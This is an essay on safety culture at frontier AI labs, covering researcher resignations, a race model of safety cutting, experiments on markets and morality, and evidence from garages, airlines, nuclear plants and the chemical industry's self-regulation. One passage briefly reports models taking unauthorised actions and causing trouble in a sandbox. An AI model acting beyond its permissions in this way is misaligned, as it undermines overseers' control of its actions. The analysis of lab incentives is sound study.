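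On 9 February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, announced his resignation. In a letter to colleagues he warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he didn't say exactly why he was leaving. The letter is evidence that a senior person felt a gap between values and conduct, but nobody can check it against a particular decision. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work and that he had been neither its head of safety nor in charge of its wider safeguards.

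Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week in a *New York Times* essay that was much more specific. She had "deep reservations" about the company's plans for advertising and about how ChatGPT might manipulate its users. When OpenAI announced the advertising in January 2026, it promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would keep conversations private from advertisers. Hitzig thought the first advertisements would probably follow these rules, but she worried that the income would give OpenAI strong reasons to override them later. Outsiders can test this prediction of erosion under commercial pressure by comparing later versions of the rules with the original promises. *Entrepreneur* also lists two co-founders of xAI who quit within 24 hours that week, but gives no safety reason for either.

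Jacob Coxon's resignation in September is more useful for comparing companies, since he had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports his view that neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would be as responsible. If Coxon is right, Anthropic succeeded in hiring people who believed in the danger, but this did not produce restraint because their safety identity became their reason for racing.

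That is one person's impression of two large companies, but two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported parts of it. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and was speaking for himself, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Neither was agreeing that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly, since a person can think the danger is enormous and also think that Anthropic should stay in the race to reduce it.

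Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If so, the people with the most influence are the most concerned about the danger, and the invented example would be too pessimistic. The lab would also have a lot to lose if Baron, Hannan and Burton's finding applies, because the long-serving staff who leave when a company changes direction would often be the most worried.

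The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that members who dislike where an organisation is heading can leave or complain, and that those who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which deprives the organisation of its best critics. Interconnects argued in 2024 that making a widely used AI system safer is more effective than building a perfectly safe one that nobody uses, so a worried researcher may do more good by staying, even though it is emotionally hard to accept that they matter less than they used to. On this view, Anthropic lost two people who might have raised objections internally when Sharma and Coxon left.

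A public resignation also affects the employees who remain, in ways that are hard to predict. Norms depend on what people expect of one another, so an employee who sees a respected colleague give up may conclude that the norm no longer holds, or may discover that someone else had the same private doubts. Coxon's resignation seems to have had the second effect on at least two people, Hubinger and Marks, who spoke up within days. They would have been less likely to speak up if they had expected to suffer for it, which counts in Anthropic's favour.

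Staff can create the same common knowledge without leaving. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which called for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development. By signing, they showed colleagues who might not have guessed it that they would support a slowdown. The signers were still a minority. Even if all of them had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, they would have made up less than a quarter of the two companies' combined staff, based on the headcounts above. Some who agreed may have been afraid to sign. But the signers risked less than they would have by refusing to work on a model, and the letter called for the ability to slow down rather than for any particular lab to do it.

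Employees' threats to leave can also work against caution. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit unless he returned, and he was back within days. Wiblin is right that companies fear losing their staff, but how they respond to that fear depends on what most of the staff want.

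According to Nolan, both companies paused some training, partly in response to these concerns, while they investigated how their models had taken unauthorised actions. OpenAI nevertheless began training a considerably more powerful model on 28 August. Executives at both companies have also denied that safety and capability inherently conflict, arguing that more powerful models mostly follow their users' intentions better. That may be true on average, but OpenAI's long-running model caused trouble in its sandbox that weaker models had not. When Amodei called for the industry to slow down, he accepted much of what Coxon said about the danger but not Coxon's conclusion about the company.

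Anthropic's next test of this kind should come around the spring of 2027. KSL reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until then. Those who joined for the mission will then be able to leave and fund the causes they care about, so the company could lose many of the people who hold its norms most strongly. Those who stay will depend less on their salaries, which should make it easier for them to object.

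## What competition and investors do to safety conduct

Critics of AI labs often claim that stronger competition makes companies less careful. Frimpong's account of ethics suppression relies on this claim, although he allows that some organisations will keep strong oversight under pressure. The claim is hard to test on the labs themselves, because all of them face fierce competition and nobody can observe the same lab without it. Economists have studied the question using a mathematical model of an AI race, experiments, and data from industries where some firms have more rivals than others.

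### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. The model works as follows:

1. Each team has a level of capability, which chance sets somewhere between zero and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.
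4. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
5. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e, or "enmity", runs from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and all n teams have settled on the same safety level, s. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to the team than having an equally careful rival win, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster slightly more likely, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is 1 or more, they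 take full precautions.

With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 1, each team settles on a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams the figure is 80%. A higher μ makes the race safer, because differences in capability then matter more and a team gains less by skimping. For μ = 2, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
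|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can judge when a risk is worth taking. When all capabilities are public, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. With maximum enmity, a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, because any more caution would make it worthwhile for the runner-up to cut its own safety and overtake. AI labs publish test scores with most new models, so their situation is probably closer to the last column of the table than to the first.

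The model assumes that precautions slow a team down, so it can't be evidence that they do. It also assumes that the race happens once and has one winner. Real labs release new models every few months, and a lab that comes second in one round can still sell its product and try again. The model also omits government and customers who prefer a safe product. Any of these differences could make caution more advantageous than it is in the model.

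One useful result, despite all this, is that teams cut safety even when a disaster would leave the team that caused it with nothing, because losing to a rival is also bad. A lab's leaders may therefore cut safety even though they would suffer from a catastrophe along with everybody else.

In the model, a team can have high enmity towards its rivals without hating them. Amodei's argument that authoritarian states must not build AI first implies high enmity towards those states, which would justify taking more risk to beat them. A strong safety identity could have a similar effect if it persuades a lab's staff that only they can be trusted with the technology, which is how Coxon described Anthropic when he resigned. To reduce enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams, sharing discoveries and merging projects. In the table, halving enmity between five teams who know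 nothing about capabilities cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

### Mice, money and repeated choices

The race model assumes that people will trade safety for advantage. Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested something close to this with 787 participants in Bonn in 2012 and reported the results in *Morals and Markets* (2013). Some participants decided alone whether to take €10 and let a laboratory mouse die, and 57 of 124 (46%) took the money. Others bargained in pairs, as buyer and seller, over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. Of the 36 sellers, 26 (72%) were willing to let it die for €10 or less. In a larger market with several buyers and sellers, the proportion was 76%, according to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*.

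Falk and Szech concluded from an experiment that markets erode moral values. *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), the University of Bonn's announcement, gives part of their explanation: people in a market share the guilt and can tell themselves that "someone else will" make the trade if they refuse. Anthropic's argument against pausing on its own has the same form. But the experiment does little to support the "someone else will" explanation. When one buyer and one seller traded as a pair, a mouse lived if either refused, so neither could truthfully say that refusing was pointless. Sellers in these pairs were still nearly as willing to let the mouse die as sellers in the larger market.

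Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, reversed the conclusion. Shoppers usually accept or refuse a set price without bargaining, as the people deciding alone did, so Breyer and Weimann regarded the solitary choice, not the bargaining, as the typical market. They also preferred to compare the share of mice killed, which barely differed between the two settings (45.9% and 47.7%).

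The share of mice that died is weaker evidence than they thought, because a deal needs two people to agree. If 45.9% of people would accept €10 or less and are paired at random, both members would accept in 21% of pairs and neither would in 29%. In the other half, only one would, and a deal depends on whether that person will take little enough to leave the other's price. So anything from 21% to 71% of the mice could have died even if no one's morals had changed.

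Breyer and Weimann's most productive objection was that Falk and Szech had changed several things at once. People deciding alone chose once, for certain payment, while the traders played ten rounds and received the money from one of them. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the market from the repetition. Their participants in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but then the experimenters would not give 60 francs to a charity for a leprosy patient's operation. Of 62 other people who judged this choice, 61 expected most of their fellow participants to call taking the money inappropriate. The table gives the share of participants who were willing to take 10 francs or less:

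| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41% | 69% |
| Two people bargain | 42% | 75% |

Repetition had a large effect, while bargaining had almost none. The ten-round figures exaggerate the effect of repetition because they count each person at the lowest price they ever accepted, but the effect remained when Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price. They claim only that Falk and Szech's data can't show that markets corrupt people, not that markets are harmless.

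The repetition result may matter more to an AI lab than the original claim. About 60% of those who decided alone over ten rounds changed their price at least once. At their strictest, 42% of these people would take 10 francs or less, much like people who chose only once, but at their laxest 89% would. The group as a whole was about as strict in the last round as in the first, so individuals wavered but the group did not become steadily laxer. Bartling and colleagues suggest that making a good choice in one round may have made people feel entitled to make a worse one in another. A lab's safety is often best judged by its laxest decision, since one unsafe release can do the damage whatever the lab decided about the others. A lab that decides afresh how cautious to be for each release has many chances to waver.

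Falk and Szech also interpreted falling prices in their larger market as a sign of moral decay. In *Where to look for the morals in markets?*, Sutter, Huber and colleagues (2019) ran markets with 640 students. In half of the markets, each trade cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. Prices mostly followed the balance between buyers and sellers, and Falk and Szech's market had two more sellers than buyers, which would push prices down even without moral decay. Moral concern instead affected the number of trades. Participants made at least 97% of possible trades when trading harmed nobody, and fewer when each trade cancelled a vaccine donation. The equivalent in AI would be the releases a lab decides against, which outsiders seldom hear about.

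### Forty-five tests of the same question

A single experiment can mislead because its result may depend on the design chosen. For *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) therefore asked independent research teams to design their own online tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour. Ninety-five teams submitted designs. The organisers drew 50 at random, and 45 of those teams delivered working software. The organisers then randomly assigned 18,123 participants to the 45 designs, about 400 to each.

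In one design, participants solved puzzles for ten pence each and reported their own scores. Those who competed won another 70 pence if they claimed to have solved more than a rival, so cheating helped them win. In another, participants competed at positioning sliders on a screen and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity, so their generosity did not affect who won.

Competition made behaviour worse by an average of 0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144) when the organisers analysed every design in the same way. This is a small effect. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect. The half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly gave no clear evidence of harm. In four designs, people dropped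 out of the competitive and non-competitive versions at different rates, and excluding those four reduced the average effect to about 0.066 standard deviations.

The effect of competition varied between designs by more than chance could explain. Huber and colleagues estimated the standard deviation of the true effect at 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten and worsen it in the rest.

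A small average effect can still matter a great deal in a company, because a slight shift in the average causes a proportionally larger change in how often the worst behaviour occurs. If one person in a thousand would do something reckless, and competition moves everyone 0.086 standard deviations towards recklessness, the number who would do it rises by about a third. Competition can also change an industry without changing anybody's character. Suppose careful and careless firms each have half of a market, but the careful ones grow by 20% a year and the careless ones by 30%. After ten years, the careful firms' share falls to 31%.

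There are equally good reasons to expect competition to have a smaller effect in a real company. Participants in these experiments dealt with strangers over small sums and never saw them again. A lab's managers have colleagues who know what they did, lawyers who warn them, and customers who may leave after a scandal. Someone who inflates a puzzle score for 70 pence does no one serious harm, and might behave very differently if lives were at stake. Data on companies are therefore better evidence than further experiments of this kind.

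### When customers want leniency

The closest real-world test comes from New York State, where private garages check whether cars pollute too much. A garage that passes a dirty car pleases its owner, who may return with repair work worth thousands of dollars a year. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and found that those with more competitors nearby passed more cars. These garages were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

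Competition raised leniency significantly more for cars built before 1996, which take a tailpipe test that mechanics can cheat on much more easily than the computerised test for newer cars. That difference wouldn't appear if places with many garages simply had cleaner cars. Each extra competitor, up to the sixth, increased leniency, but by less than the one before. Garages whose customers were unlikely to go elsewhere changed their behaviour less.

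New garages, which had few regular customers and poor odds of survival, were more likely than established ones to become lenient when they faced competition. The same may be true of new AI companies. The three companies that failed the Future of Life Institute's index, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, were all founded in 2023. But new companies have also had less time to write the policies that raise their grades, so the grades are only weak evidence that they take more risks.

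Credit ratings are a similar case, because the companies whose debt an agency rates usually pay for the rating. Moody's and S&P dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, gained market share. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that ratings from Moody's and S&P then rose and became worse at predicting which borrowers would default. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. Fitch may have grown most in industries whose ratings were high for other reasons.

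Competition alone doesn't determine how lenient a credit rating agency will be. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers government debt ratings from 2000 to 2016 and finds that S&P's and Moody's ratings rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. Its results also suggest that pressure from regulators weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

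Carmakers have cheated on emissions, most famously Volkswagen, which fitted cars with devices that detected emissions tests. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research linking fiercer competition to more cheating. The research measured competition by a carmaker's market share and by the number of similar models available to buyers.

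In all these industries, the customer gains from leniency and somebody else bears the harm. AI fits this pattern only partly. A customer who wants a model with fewer refusals resembles the owner of a polluting car, but one who wants a model that obeys its permissions is asking for more safety. An evaluator that a lab chooses and pays is in much the same position as the garage that tests the car.

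### Airlines, factories and nuclear plants

Competition can also weaken safety by leaving companies short of money. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits were associated with more accidents and incidents, particularly at smaller airlines. A struggling airline may postpone maintenance or rely on less experienced crews. Its owners also have less to lose from a crash if the company may soon be bankrupt.

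Even so, competition itself may not have made flying more dangerous. The American government stopped controlling airline fares and routes in 1978, which exposed airlines to much more competition. Rose noted in a later review, *Fear of Flying?* (1992), that accident rates kept falling. Federal safety rules had stayed in force, and aircraft and navigation were improving. The two findings could both be true if weak finances increased the risk at particular airlines while safety improved across the industry.

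Investors' expectations may affect safety even in profitable companies. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel, in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), compared workplace injuries with financial analysts' profit forecasts. Companies that just met or narrowly beat the forecast had higher rates of injury and illness than companies that missed it or beat it comfortably. The first group had increased workloads and cut spending they could postpone, such as maintenance and training. A manager who is a cent short of the forecast can make up the difference this way, and the extra injuries don't appear in that quarter's accounts.

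This pattern is more persuasive than a simple link between low profits and injuries because companies on either side of the forecast differed. If poor management caused both low profits and injuries, companies that missed their forecasts should have had the most injuries, but they didn't. The pattern was also stronger where unions were scarcer and where insurance premiums responded less to injury claims, so managers seem to have cut back on safety most where doing so had the fewest consequences for the company.

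The best evidence against the claim comes from nuclear power, where the stakes are closer to those AI labs describe. When American states opened their electricity markets to competition, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies. The utilities could usually pass their costs on to customers, while the new owners had to make money by selling power at market prices. Some officials feared the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

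In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman compared changes in safety at nuclear reactors that were sold with changes at those that were not. Safety didn't deteriorate after the sales, and by some measures it improved. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had already found, in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10% improvement in reactors' operating performance, mainly because shutdowns were fewer and shorter.

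These results fit together because an unexpected reactor shutdown is a safety problem that also costs the owner money, since the reactor sells no electricity until it restarts. Owners who kept the revenue from each extra day of operation had a stronger reason to prevent the faults that stop a reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept inspectors at every plant throughout, so Hausman's study can't show what competition would do without a strict regulator.

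The study also provides little evidence about meltdowns, because neither group of reactors had one, so Hausman had to measure safety by more frequent events. If the same faults cause small and large incidents, fewer small incidents suggest a lower risk of large ones. But an owner could reduce ordinary shutdowns while neglecting a rare danger that doesn't affect day-to-day power sales, such as a flood that would overwhelm the backup generators.

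### Who pays for the harm

Competition strengthened the profit motive for both the nuclear owners and the New York garages. But nuclear owners lost revenue when something went wrong, while garages lost customers when they did their job properly. Competition seems to weaken safety when a company can leave others to bear the consequences of its unsafe conduct, and can strengthen it when the company bears them itself.

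The experiments don't confirm this. In 26 of Huber and colleagues' 45 designs, moral behaviour affected a participant's chance of winning, and in the other 19 it did not. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between the two groups of designs, although they had limited statistical power to detect one. People in a small experiment may bend a rule simply because they are competing, whereas companies calculate what they would gain. The condition explains the field studies better than the experiments, and the evidence for it comes from only a handful of industries.

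A crash is very expensive for an airline, yet less profitable airlines had more accidents, so a company must be able to afford precautions as well as have a reason to take them. The cost of an accident must also arrive while the people who made the decision still care about it. The prospect of a higher insurance premium next year will not stop a manager who has to meet this quarter's forecast from cutting precautions.

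The largest difficulty for AI labs is that a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a lab worth $500 billion can release a model now or wait, and waiting would cost it $2 billion in profit. Releasing now carries a 0.1% chance of causing $50 trillion in harm. The expected harm to the world is $50 billion, 25 times what the lab would gain. But even if a court made the company pay everything it owned, its shareholders would lose at most $500 billion, so their expected loss is only $0.5 billion and they would do better by releasing.

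The same company would take great care over a fault that annoyed its customers. If the fault had a 10% chance of costing $30 billion in lost business, its expected cost would be $3 billion, enough to justify a delay to fix it. We should therefore expect competition to make AI models more reliable in ways that customers notice, but to do much less to prevent rare disasters and injuries to bystanders, or even to make them more likely. A lab's good record on problems customers notice is weak evidence of how it handles these other risks.

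Managers have reasons besides shareholders' losses to avoid a catastrophe. Many would be appalled to cause one and would die in the worst ones. The race model shows why such motives may not be enough if managers also fear a rival's success. These reasons can still make managers much more careful where one company has a comfortable lead or rivals trust one another.

### Companies that sell shares to the public

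Stock markets bring in investors who have no connection with a company's founders and can sell at any moment. In *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2015), Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales studied how this affects integrity, using Great Place to Work Institute surveys that asked employees whether managers' actions matched their words and whether managers were honest and ethical in business. Companies performed better where employees rated managers highly on both, but publicly traded companies were less able to sustain integrity than private ones.

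Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales suggest that integrity pays in the long run but costs money at first. A manager who keeps an expensive promise preserves employees' trust, but investors see only the drop in that quarter's profit. But private companies also differ from public ones in size, age and ownership, so going public may not have caused the whole difference in integrity. The surveys also measure integrity in general rather than safety. An honest company can still build something dangerous, and employees who trust their managers may be less inclined to question them.

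Anthropic has faced this pressure since its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus is more reliable evidence of its profits than an anonymous report would be, because a company can be sued for misleading investors in one. Given Rose's findings, the profit is mildly reassuring, since Anthropic can afford precautions that a struggling company might not. However, its high fixed costs mean that this could change quickly.

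A public share price also makes the financial cost of caution visible every day. If Anthropic's shares fell 10% from the offer price, the charitable causes its co-founders have promised to support would lose more than $11 billion. Staff who can't yet sell their shares also have a reason to watch the price, because their own wealth depends on it.

Investors can influence a lab even when its shares aren't publicly traded, as OpenAI has shown. When its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft, its largest investor, offered jobs to him and any colleagues who wanted to follow. The offer made employees' threat to leave believable, although Microsoft had no vote on the board. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft said its stake of roughly 27% was worth about $135 billion, which implied that the company was worth $500 billion. The parties agreed on that valuation privately,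 so public investors might have valued the company differently.

Researchers could use Caskey and Ozel's method to test whether the stock market changes Anthropic's conduct. Once analysts have published several years of profit forecasts, a researcher could check whether the company shortens its safety tests or moves staff off safety work in quarters when it only just meets those forecasts. That would require dated records of how long each test took and who worked on it. Eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic decided to delay a training run. That is encouraging, but investors did not yet have a series of quarterly results by which to judge the company.

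## Can cheap symbolic commitments sustain a norm?

Statements, titles and oaths cost a lab far less than tests, monitoring and delays, so a company would save a great deal if symbols could keep a safety norm alive by themselves. Sceptics have a good argument that they can't:

1. Under competition, a company has to pay for a safety norm again and again, because every new model brings another chance to gain by cutting corners.
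2. A symbol that is cheap to keep doesn't change what it costs the company to break the norm, and insincere companies can copy it.
3. Newcomers learn a norm from what their colleagues do, rather than from what the company says.
4. Cheap symbols alone therefore cannot sustain the norm.

This conclusion applies only to symbolic commitments on their own. The agency Tilcsik studied adopted a policy for show and ended up following it, but it had hired people who believed in the policy, so the case doesn't contradict the conclusion.

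### What it costs to keep a norm

A simple condition makes the argument easier to test. Suppose that following the norm on some occasion would cost a company c in lost profit. If the company breaks the norm instead, there is a chance q that somebody exposes the breach, and exposure brings a penalty k, such as a fine or the loss of customers. The company's members also feel some discomfort at a breach, whether or not anybody exposes it, and m is what they would give up to avoid that feeling. The company keeps the norm when

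c ≤ q × k + m

With c = 100, k = 300 and m = 10, the threshold for keeping the norm is a 0.3 chance of exposure. If the chance is 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.2 × 300 + 10 = 70, which is less than c, so the company breaks the norm. If the chance is 0.5, the right-hand side is 160, so the company keeps it.

The first premise concerns c, which arises again with every model and is sometimes much higher than usual, for example when a rival is about to launch. If a norm has a 90% chance of holding at each release, independently of the others, it has only about a 35% chance of holding ten times in a row.

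The table starts from the case where the company breaks the norm and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | c | q × k + m | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.2 × 300 + 10 = 70 | Broken |
| Better inspection raises q to 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 × 300 + 10 = 160 | Kept |
| A public promise raises k to 450 | 100 | 0.2 × 450 + 10 = 100 | Only just kept |
| An oath doubles m to 20 | 100 | 0.2 × 300 + 20 = 80 | Broken |
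| Rivals delay too, which lowers c to 60 | 60 | 0.2 × 300 + 10 = 70 | Kept |

A symbol does little for q, because it adds no inspection. It might raise k, since customers may punish a company more for breaking its word than for never having given it. But a company that expects to escape exposure will discount the extra penalty, which is why k has to rise by half in the table to make up a gap of 30. An oath works on m, where any increase counts in full, but the m that matters is that of whoever makes the decision. An engineer's conscience affects a release only if she can stop it, expose it or persuade somebody who can.

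Some evidence from China suggests that companies do weigh exposure and penalties. In *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2005) studied companies there that were certified to standards set by ISO, the international standards body. The companies chose how far to comply based on their customers' preferences, how closely those customers monitored them, the sanctions they expected and their own capabilities, so certification left them considerable freedom over how much to do.

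### Agreement that nobody has voiced

The best reply to the first premise is that the sacrifice a norm requires depends partly on what people expect of one another. Engineers who want another month of testing may keep quiet because each wrongly expects to be the only one asking for it, much as the landlords underestimated each other's tolerance. Taking an oath together or signing a joint letter can correct that mistake with almost no sacrifice.

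Something similar could work between labs. In the last row of the table, a lab that would not delay alone would delay if its rivals did. If every lab is in that position, exchanging statements may be enough to get them all to wait. But c could also rise when rivals wait, because a lab that didn't wait might win their customers. If c rose to 120, the lab would want its rivals to delay while it broke the norm, so it would promise to wait whether or not it meant to.

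Coordination is therefore more promising inside a company than between competitors, but it removes only the fear of speaking up. The company still has to spend the month on testing, and do so again for the next model.

### Signals and cheap talk

The second premise is that insincere companies can copy a cheap symbol. This matters because investors, customers and recruits can't directly see how careful a lab is. Economists call an action a "signal" if it reveals a hidden quality like this because those without it would find the action too expensive.

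Suppose a reputation for care is worth 50 to any lab. A statement of principles costs 1, so careful and careless labs both publish one, and outsiders learn nothing from it. Now suppose letting outside evaluators test every model before release costs a careful lab 30, since it would have done much of the work anyway. It costs a careless lab 80, because the evaluators keep finding faults that it has to fix. Only the careful lab will agree to the testing, so outsiders can tell the two apart.

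An action is a good signal of a lab's commitment to safety only if it costs careless labs more than careful ones. If a safety advertising campaign cost every lab 30, both careful and careless labs would still buy one, and outsiders couldn't use it to tell them apart.

"Cheap talk" is a message that requires no sacrifice to send and that nobody can enforce. It can still be informative when the sender has no reason to mislead. Two colleagues who want to meet, for example, can believe each other about where they will be. A lab that discovers a flaw in software its rivals also use may have good reason to warn them truthfully. But a careless lab gains from appearing careful to customers who would benefit from knowing that it isn't. Talk is least reliable when interests conflict in this way, unless somebody can later hold the speaker to it.

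### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

American chemical companies tried a shared commitment on a large scale. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and the public barely distinguished one company from another. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which it required all members to adopt.

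The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 recommended practices between them. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the codes prescribed activities and left results to each company. One code required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't say by how much, so a scheme to use less office paper could have satisfied it. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and nobody outside checked. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a member for falling short.

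King and Lenox used emissions data that 3,606 facilities reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, so membership was a weak sign that a company was dirtier than average for its sector.

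Members also improved no faster than other companies. In King and Lenox's simpler comparison, members improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for fixed differences between companies. That stricter method had little data because it relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of emissions reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' rate rose by about two.

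One explanation is that the programme directed attention towards the companies outside it. King and Lenox also consider the more innocent possibility that members reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. Companies were not randomly assigned to the programme, so the study can't show what members would have done without it. Still, it covers ten years of real conduct and is strong evidence against a large benefit to members.

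The most worrying idea in the paper is that a common code can act as a "smoke screen". Without a common code, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could use the differences to identify the worst. Once every company has adopted the same code, they look alike, so a symbol could reduce the chance of exposure. In the worked example, a fall in q from 0.5 to 0.2 would lead the company to break a norm it would otherwise keep, so the second premise may overstate how much symbols help.

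A shared reputation can also weaken the penalty. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the harm from a failure is often shared across the industry. Suppose a breach does 300 of damage, but two-thirds falls on other companies. The company responsible then faces a penalty k of only 100, and even a 0.5 chance of exposure gives 0.5 × 100 + 10 = 60, which is too little.

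Safety frameworks could create the same problem in AI, because they are much alike and graders can rank only their text. King and Lenox could compare the chemical industry's codes with companies' conduct because American law required companies to report each plant's emissions. Nobody has a comparable record of how AI labs behave, so a study like theirs would be impossible today.

The chemical industry moved away from self-assessment. By 2002, it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders had to verify, according to Duke Chronicle's *fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later concluded, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes have an outside source of discipline, such as campaigners or the threat of regulation, and clear, impartial checks on compliance.

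### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

Some companies do follow through on such promises. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to finding and correcting their own violations. Facilities were more likely to keep this commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

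The effect of surveillance fits the condition, because more inspection raises q. Watching competitors also helps, because it reduces the profit a company gives up by complying when others cheat. The result about threats is more surprising, because a larger k should make a company more careful. A likely explanation is that facilities that promised under threat were often trying to escape punishment and had little m, whereas those that volunteered already cared. Threats may also reduce m by making compliance a matter of calculation rather than principle. The study compares facilities that differed in other ways, so it can't show which explanation is right.

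Either way, the commitments had the least effect on the companies that most needed to improve. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on an organisation's moral motives but can't replace enforcement. The AI companies' commitments to the White House were voluntary, which counts in their favour on these findings, but nobody was monitoring compliance.

### Oaths and reminders

The first half of the second premise, that a cheap symbol doesn't change the disincentive to break a norm, is false if the symbol makes people more uncomfortable about breaking it. Experiments on honesty test this directly. In the largest, *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld et al., 2024) had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States play an online game in which they could gain real money by evading tax. Some took one of 21 oaths first, and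 others took none. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

So a few words can change behaviour, at least a little and for a few minutes. The other 11 oaths had no statistically significant benefit, although expert researchers had proposed and selected all of them. Zickfeld and colleagues also found that neither experts nor laypeople could predict which oaths would work best. A lab that wrote an oath for its staff would have little idea whether it worked unless it ran a trial.

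*Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a similarly modest effect across several experiments. If half of a group would cheat without an oath, the average result implies that about 44% would cheat after taking one. In one experiment, the oath made people more dishonest, which the paper attributes to resentment at having to take it.

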